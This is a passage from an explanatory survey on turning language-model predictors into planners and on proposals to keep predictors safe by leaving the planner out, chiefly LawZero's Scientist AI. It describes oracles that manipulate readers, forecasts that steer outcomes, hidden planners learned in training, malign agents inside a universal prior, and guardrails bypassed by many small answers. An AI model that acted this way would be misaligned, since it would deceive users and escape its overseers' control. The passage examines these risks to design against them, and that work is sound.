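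The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*. This term from the theory of causation means setting a variable from outside instead of observing what value it takes. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The update rules for someone else's action and for the model's own action, written $do(a)$, are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

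$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The rule for the model's own action omits $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken that action, so the model learns only from the action's consequences.

Ortega and colleagues tested both rules on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This should make arm 3 less likely to be the best, and under the intervention rule the probability that it is the best falls from 20% to 8%. If the model treats the pull as an expert's choice, that probability rises to 33%. In three runs of 20 pulls each, the model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that used interventions found the best arm every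 time.

AIXI avoids the problem because its predictor assigns no probability to actions, so an action alone can't change the weight of any hypothesis. A language model predicts its own words the same way it predicts everyone else's, so it can treat them as evidence of what the writer knew or intended. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then treat its guess as a fact.

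According to Ortega and colleagues, this error is small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the writer knew. They also warn that conditioning on success can cause self-delusion. If a trader got rich, the market was probably favourable, but a model's decision to aim for riches is not evidence about the market.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's action. The expert has to be available during training because recordings, however many, can't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently.

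Feedback from the environment can also help correct a model's predictions about its own actions. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The last five digits of the code changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model wrongly predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. Further training on its own attempts mainly corrected this error, a measure of which fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

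Large language models have a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total and gave them both the plan and the numbers. The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the more new errors the models made, and this happened with larger models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict the most likely continuation, and text with many mistakes is likely to contain more.

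Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them aim for correct answers instead of likely text. But their earlier reasoning was missing from the record, so they may have worked out each step from scratch. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without this training, which supports the second explanation.

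### Running the model in a loop with tools

A *scaffold* is an ordinary program that lets a language model take a series of actions:

1. It gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search query.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

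A simple scaffold of this kind stores the history and carries out actions, but it doesn't compare possible futures, so it isn't a planner. Any planning takes place in the text the model writes or inside the network.

The loop still makes new tasks possible. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The model must search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search many times can't replace this sequence.

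A language model can have the right information and still act poorly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They used probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given that information. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason in writing first.

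The probes identified the model's exact position less often after reasoning (13% of the time) than before (35%), so clearer information doesn't explain why reasoning helped. The figures for lost value are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall anyway.

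Written reasoning also seems to be part of how the model decides. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. The probability it gave to the action it eventually took averaged 0.35 early in the reasoning and 0.92 near the end. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through, so a large part of the text came after the decision.

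### Search around a language model

A search program can use a language model to predict the results of actions. This is the closest of the four methods to AIXI's design. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model that reads a position and a move, writes the new position, and lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. A Monte Carlo tree search then uses these predictions to explore possible games, without a chess program to supply the rules.

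| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The gain of 286 points means the model with the longest search should score about 84% against the same model without search. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings assume fast games, which the searching versions would be too slow to play.

They also trained the model to write out a search tree before choosing a move. It played better when it could write a larger tree. Because the search was part of the model's own text, there was no separate planner that could be removed.

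Schultz and colleagues' model learned only from games, using position values estimated by strong game-playing programs, and it can't hold a conversation. They leave open how to estimate the value of a position in a general conversation, where no such program exists. Zhu describes web-browsing agents that use a language model as a separate simulator, but warns that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long sequences.

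### Reinforcement learning changes the predictor

Reinforcement learning changes the network, while conditioning, scaffolds and external search can leave it as it is. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes features of the correct solutions more likely and features of the incorrect ones less likely. Retraining on wins in the card game is a simpler form that uses only the successes.

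*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes that current practice typically treats the predictive model as "a mere initialization for the policy". Developers train the model further with model-free reinforcement learning, which reinforces what worked in the past, instead of adding a planner that uses the model's predictions of how the world will change. In the paper's own theory, an agent predicts its actions and the world jointly, so prediction remains central to each decision.

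G. and Lindsey found signs that the later training changes what the model's probabilities mean. They had five models answer the same questions, then measured how uncertain each model was about the next token as it read the answers. Each model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. A base model showed no such difference.

In one 32-billion-parameter model, the effect first appeared after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers. At that stage it appeared only in text marked as the assistant's. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Models with this later training also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word. When asked to think of a food, for example, they chose the same one far more often than base models did.

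A base model's probabilities are forecasts of what some writer will put next. After the model is turned into an agent, its probabilities also partly reflect what the model itself is going to write. The remedy for self-delusion requires a model to treat its own text as a choice, and recognizing that text is a step towards this. But the experiments don't show that models update their beliefs in this way.

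### New abilities or existing ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose better among solutions it could already produce, the ability came from the predictor. Researchers test this by giving the original model many tries. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If the original model matches the trained one when given enough tries, training has made the model more reliable without making new problems solvable.

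*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that in mathematics and programming, base models could already produce the solutions used by models trained with reinforcement learning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during this training. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

Tools may make a difference. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching, and compared reinforcement learning with imitating expert solutions to the same questions. They allowed 64 tries at each test problem. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind became solvable (+) or stopped being solvable (−).

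| Type of problem | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | +3, −3 | +5, −0 |
| Two independent searches | +5, −1 | +5, −2 |
| Second search depends on the first | +5, −1 | +3, −7 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. After imitation, the agent could solve five more mathematics problems even though neither kind of training included mathematics, so changes of this size may be chance. The direct comparison is clearer, because among the questions with dependent searches, nine were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. The original model had already learned to follow instructions, so it was not a pure predictor.

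Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from a study in which the researchers knew all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a network to expand and shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right letter within a limited amount of text. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

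Reinforcement learning led the network to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". With 1,024 tries, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. Training only on successful solutions improved the network faster at first but then stalled, because those solutions often contained invalid steps, which the network also learned. Reinforcement learning used failed attempts too, which made invalid steps less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion in the abilities of an existing language model that learned to simplify logic circuits.

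Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the conflicting results depend on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. If it lacks the skills, the model needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every step but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get learning started.

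The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not finished pretraining. On school mathematics problems, this improved the model's success rate both on a single try and within 32 tries. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

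These findings give the predictor a large role, because it determines which solutions can be reached. But in the study by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the network used rules it had learned in pretraining to build shortcuts that were new procedures. The findings therefore don't support the idea that the predictor already contains everything of value and only needs a planner to bring it out.

### Why language models are an imperfect test

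Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who have goals. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a writer as someone who has beliefs and desires, forms intentions and writes accordingly. A network that predicts such text well may have to predict the effects of a writer's plans. Some base models prepare a rhyme before they write the line, and they may have learned this from poets who planned ahead. This behaviour doesn't show that broad prediction would lead to planning if the data came from a source without goals, such as the weather. No comparison can remove this influence from a language model, because agents produce language.

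The later training also makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from better prediction, better planning, or both, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights for each. Zhai and colleagues found that their agent improved mostly in how it used the information it retrieved, not in what it searched for. Using information well can involve both predicting results and choosing among them, so this finding does not separate the two.

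Outsiders usually can't make even these comparisons for leading commercial models, because developers disclose little about the training data and rarely release the base model. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that when a trained model does something new, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked the behaviour or only produced it rarely, or whether the pretraining data already contained examples. Most before-and-after results therefore come from smaller, openly available models, and training may have changed the leading models in ways that these results don't show.

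## Proposals to keep a general predictor safe by leaving out the planner

Developers turn predictors into agents because agents can do more, but some safety researchers would build a very capable predictor without a planner. If the worst risks of advanced AI come from systems that pursue goals, a system that only answers questions might offer many of the benefits without those risks. In AIXI's formula, this would mean keeping the universal mixture and deleting the maxima and the rewards.

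### Oracles and tools

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed precautions for oracles, many of which restrict what the AI can do, for instance by isolating it physically or resetting it between questions. They thought an oracle would be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, since its answers might manipulate the people who read them. An oracle can also have a goal, such as maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for achieving that goal.

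Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization. His example was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to the user. A tool AI therefore still has a planner and lacks only the step of carrying out the chosen action.

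Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that omitting this step gives less protection than it seems to. A driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan in a more complicated field may have too many consequences for anyone to read, so the tool would have to select a few to report. If it selected reports by how users were likely to respond, it would favour persuasive reports over accurate ones.

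### The three pillars of agency

*Scientist AI* is a more ambitious proposal, because its designers want to leave out the goal and the planner as well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues published the design in 2025. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded the same year, is developing it.

The design starts from an account of agency with three pillars, each a matter of degree:

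- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others when nothing else distinguishes them.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by reporting probabilities, and is supposed to have no goals.

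*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of the system by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates goal-directedness with two classifiers. The one that learns to give accurate probabilities has no preference, while the one that learns under a rule giving double weight to one class counts as having one. By the same standard, a model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, though it may behave as if it were because it imitates people, who have goals.

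### Data that attribute claims to sources

LawZero's remedy for imitation is *contextualization*, which rewrites the training data so that claims come with their sources. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as something someone said at a certain time and place. The truth of each such claim becomes a hidden variable that the system must estimate from all the evidence.

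*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. Suppose the product has a 50% chance of being safe before the statement, and the company would make the statement 99% of the time if the product were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. The statement then raises the probability to only 52%. If an independent tester would say the same thing 95% of the time about a safe product and 10% of the time about an unsafe one, the tester's statement alone raises the probability from 50% to 90%. The difference comes entirely from the source, since both statements might use the same words.

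Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out requirements for contextualization but don't provide a finished algorithm. The system also might not learn to handle factual questions about politics or everyday life, because few statements outside science and mathematics qualify as facts. To address this, they propose that whenever someone in the data claims X, training must also make the system estimate whether X is true. They list the success of this method among the assumptions that still need testing.

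### The estimator and the generator

Scientist AI has two main components. The *estimator* gives the probability that a statement is true. The *generator* produces hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to assess. If the question is whether a drug will work, the generator might produce a possible biological mechanism. If the estimator gives that mechanism a 40% chance of being real, and gives the drug an 80% chance of working if the mechanism is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, the drug's overall chance of working is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%.

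Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only of the estimator. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because they have no effect until the estimator has evaluated them. In the theory of proof systems, a weak but reliable verifier can similarly use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

The estimator is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior over causal theories written in ordinary language, mathematics and code. As in Solomonoff induction, short theories that fit the data get the most weight. Bengio and colleagues expect the approach to need less data than current methods, because a theory can be much shorter than the answers that follow from it. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large network. Once the system has a good theory, it can train its estimator on simulated examples. In Go, however, the rules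 are known in advance, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such approaches have generally been less successful when a system has to learn its world model.

### Training without feedback on consequences

Unlike reinforcement learning, Scientist AI's training must satisfy *consequence invariance*, which means that it never adjusts or selects a predictor based on the effects of the predictor's outputs. Training instead compares the predictor's estimates with what a fixed set of data supports. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, because training penalizes wrong answers.

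The 2026 paper expresses this requirement as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Published forecasts affect the movement, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting a probable rise whenever it is below 5 and a probable fall whenever it is above. This requires forecasting a probable rise at both 4 and −4. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't do this, because if it forecasts a probable rise at 4, it must forecast a probable fall at −4.

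The symmetry would still let a predictor steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also apply the requirement to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors. Outsiders would find it hard to verify the property from behaviour alone.

### What LawZero has tested

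The case for Scientist AI combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that designers can leave out the planner, that the trained system will then pursue no goals, and that the system will be safe when people use it.

Designers can leave out a planner, as they did with Othello-GPT, but whether the trained system pursues goals depends on what training produces. The claim that Scientist AI will pursue none rests on theory. Safety also depends on who asks the system questions and what they do with the answers.

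LawZero hasn't yet reported results for a complete Scientist AI. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, proposes experiments to test the case's assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Researchers have tested one ingredient, a method for sampling causal theories in proportion to their probability, but only on specialized problems with short theories. A published LawZero experiment found that language models can detect and locate disturbances to their own activations, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, so it doesn't test the parts of Scientist AI.

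### Whether training could produce a hidden planner

As the Sokoban agent shows, a network designed without a planner may still learn to plan. The 2026 safety case addresses this with a theorem. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if its answers raise the chance of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, even after a safety filter has checked them. At every stage of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

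Randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

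Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are probably small. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and training doesn't reward it for coordinating them. In their example, a predictor acts as the safety filter for a mental-health chatbot, and causing serious harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$.

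The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors probably wouldn't be. A single learned habit, such as trusting a certain style of message, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The proof is short algebra, so the result depends on the two numbers, and nobody can compute either of them directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so it is hard even to sample the ones that do. A search that found dangerous predictors could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large, but a failed search wouldn't show that it is small.

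Look-ahead that only improves predictions isn't dangerous by this definition. The theorem makes clear that critics would have to show it could develop into a lasting goal, and the inspected networks provide little evidence of that.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world without any hidden planner, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers follow a published forecast of whether it will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, most leave their money in the bank, and its chance of failure is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance of failure is 95%.

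| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 20% and 95% are both correct once published, but the error is smaller for 95% because the outcome is then less uncertain. If training rewards accuracy after publication, it will favour the forecast that probably ruins the bank. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of someone doing this more deliberately, in which a World Cup footballer predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

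Consequence invariance removes this reward, because the training data are already fixed when the predictor makes its forecasts. The results of published forecasts may enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. Developers must also avoid choosing between versions based on what happened after release. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would violate consequence invariance even if its training code satisfied it.

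Someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which receives a score only when a random event has erased its answer before anyone could read it. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle's best answer is then always 30%, and it can't raise its score by influencing customers. But if the chance falls to 20% when customers read "30%", the forecast is wrong whenever they read it.

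LawZero instead asks what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, and repeats the question for different answers. For the bank, the prediction would be 20% if the published forecast were 20% or 30%, and 95% if it were 95%. Ordinary code outside the predictor can then choose between 20% and 95%, the two forecasts that would still be correct once published. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future, while the 2026 paper allows choosing the one with less predicted harm. Both rules select 20% in this example.

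Sometimes no forecast would come true once published. For example, if a warning of traffic jams keeps drivers at home and a forecast of clear roads brings them out, every published forecast may be wrong. In such cases, the code in the 2026 paper publishes the forecast that is least inconsistent with the effects of publishing it.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating these counterfactual questions accurately as an open problem. The predictor has to predict what would follow from an answer it has never given. AIXI has much the same difficulty with actions it has never tried. The 2026 paper proposes creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well lessons from such cases would apply to a bank run.

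Code that picks the less harmful forecast is a small planner, since it compares predicted futures and selects an action. Scientist AI therefore moves planning out of the trained network and into code that people can inspect.

### Agents among the hypotheses

A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior perfectly might still be unsafe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that a universal prior may give a lot of weight to hypotheses that contain agents with aims of their own:

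1. Some short programs simulate simple universes. If they run long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in them.
2. These beings might realize that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make important decisions, and might want to influence those decisions.
3. They could make an easily located part of their universe reproduce the data that the predictor sees. A program that runs their universe and prints that part would then fit the data perfectly.
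4. When a prediction really mattered, they could change the output to suit their aims.

Such a program could be shorter than the correct hypothesis. The correct one has to specify which of the vast number of places in our universe the data come from, while the beings would look for places where important decisions depend on predictions.

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total error, and one error at the wrong moment might be enough to cause harm. If the program is 10 bits shorter than the correct hypothesis, it starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps this advantage until it makes a false prediction, which eliminates it.

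Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that hidden aims make a theory longer and so reduce its weight. This works against a theory to which someone has added a goal, but in Christiano's argument the goals evolve inside a program that is already short. They also reply that a real network has limited computing power, so using any of it for plotting makes the network's predictions worse. This second reply is more persuasive, because no practical system could simulate a universe until life evolved. It suggests that the problem belongs mainly to the ideal predictor, though they say the threat needs more research.

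The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent itself. If that hypothesis became likely, the generator's explanations should reveal it, and the predictor should expect the agent to cause harm and so become more cautious. But the beings in Christiano's argument control everything their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict that a harmful answer is harmless. The theorem does not protect against this because it measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities. The paper acknowledges that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant dangers is a separate question.

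Christiano's argument is also very speculative. The beings would have to guess which predictor to target and how it encodes its data. Their program's length also depends on the arbitrary choice of universal machine.

### Planning with the answers

Anyone who can query a good predictor can use it to plan. A short program could list 1,000 possible actions, get the predictor's probability that each would achieve some goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar danger in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answers, and feeds the results back in. The user may unintentionally create an agent this way.

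LawZero's main defence is a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to check its own answers before release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that revealing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the system withholds the answer.

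Judging answers one at a time may not be enough. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.1. If 50 answers each come close to this limit and their effects add up, they can raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to about 13%. The 2026 paper therefore treats the safety of a whole series of answers as an additional assumption, which developers have to check for each use.

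Fornasiere and colleagues also expect to restrict access. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. But "If I do X, will Y happen?" is a factual question about the user's own action, and a program can plan using only the answers to such questions. Blocking them all would make the system much less useful for science and policy. The guardrail would therefore have to distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones, which requires someone to define harm. Bengio and colleagues call choosing that definition very difficult and leave it to people.

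LawZero's safety case excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor, though LawZero says it is working on such agents. *AI Safety* describes Scientist AI as complementary to checks on the whole system.

### Discovery and experiments

Science often advances when someone chooses an experiment to settle a question. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would have no goal of doing this. If two theories fit all the data equally well, it would average their predictions without seeking evidence to decide between them. It could therefore make slower progress than a system that seeks such evidence.

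A predictor can still achieve a lot with existing data. Bengio and colleagues point to the prediction of protein structures, a major advance that didn't require an agent. But passive observation can't settle some questions, such as which of two lights that always come on together controls the other. A predictor can learn the answer only if someone has already disconnected one of the lights and recorded what happened.

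The 2025 paper proposes that the AI suggest experiments and people decide whether to carry them out. Its experiment generator would favour experiments predicted to reveal the most about which theory is right. Good suggestions could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and an experiment can show whether a chosen group contains that gene. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, while splitting the remaining candidates in half each time takes 10. A predictor can help choose the groups without running any experiments itself.

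The experiment generator resembles the information-seeking version of AIXI, except that it doesn't carry out the experiments it chooses. It is therefore a planner whose goal is knowledge, and it could have the same problems as other planners. For example, an experiment might look informative because it tampers with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such experiments, use the guardrail to check the rest, and have the generator assume that the AI's own computations lie outside the world it is studying.

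The lack of an active experimenter matters more in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check many candidate solutions at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. When an experiment takes weeks, waiting a day for human approval adds little delay, and choosing the right experiment matters a great deal. An AI that suggests experiments could then provide much of the benefit of one that runs them. Human approval would slow the work much more in a laboratory where robots complete thousands of tests a day.

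### Competition from agents

Even if a predictor without a planner is safe, people may prefer agents. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents have an economic advantage over tools because they can act without waiting for a person to read and approve their advice. He also argued that acting improves thinking. Choosing which data to collect, which calculation to run next or how to train a network is itself an action, so a system that learns to choose well may also become the better predictor.

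Experiments that removed search from MuZero support this second argument, because planning during training improved what the network learned. But the tasks were games and simulated control, not general prediction.

Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that the system as a whole can search the web, run programs and consult databases, as long as ordinary code directs these steps. A learned component could also choose which tool to use, if its training rewarded only more accurate answers and not effects on the world. This would recover some of the advantages Gwern describes. But they also say the safety case does not cover training the predictor on its own interactions and their results. That rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to turn language models into capable agents.

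Technical design can't solve the commercial problem. Bengio and colleagues also call for laws, legal incentives and international treaties, and they want Scientist AI to act as a guardrail by supervising the agents that others build. This makes competition a safety problem too, because they require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it supervises. If agents improve faster than predictors, Scientist AI will eventually be less capable than the agents it supervises.

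A weaker guardrail might be enough if judging a plan is easier than inventing one, as it is in the proof systems that inspired the estimator and generator. Judging isn't always easier for actions in the world, as the weak value estimates in *Beyond Visual Quality* showed.
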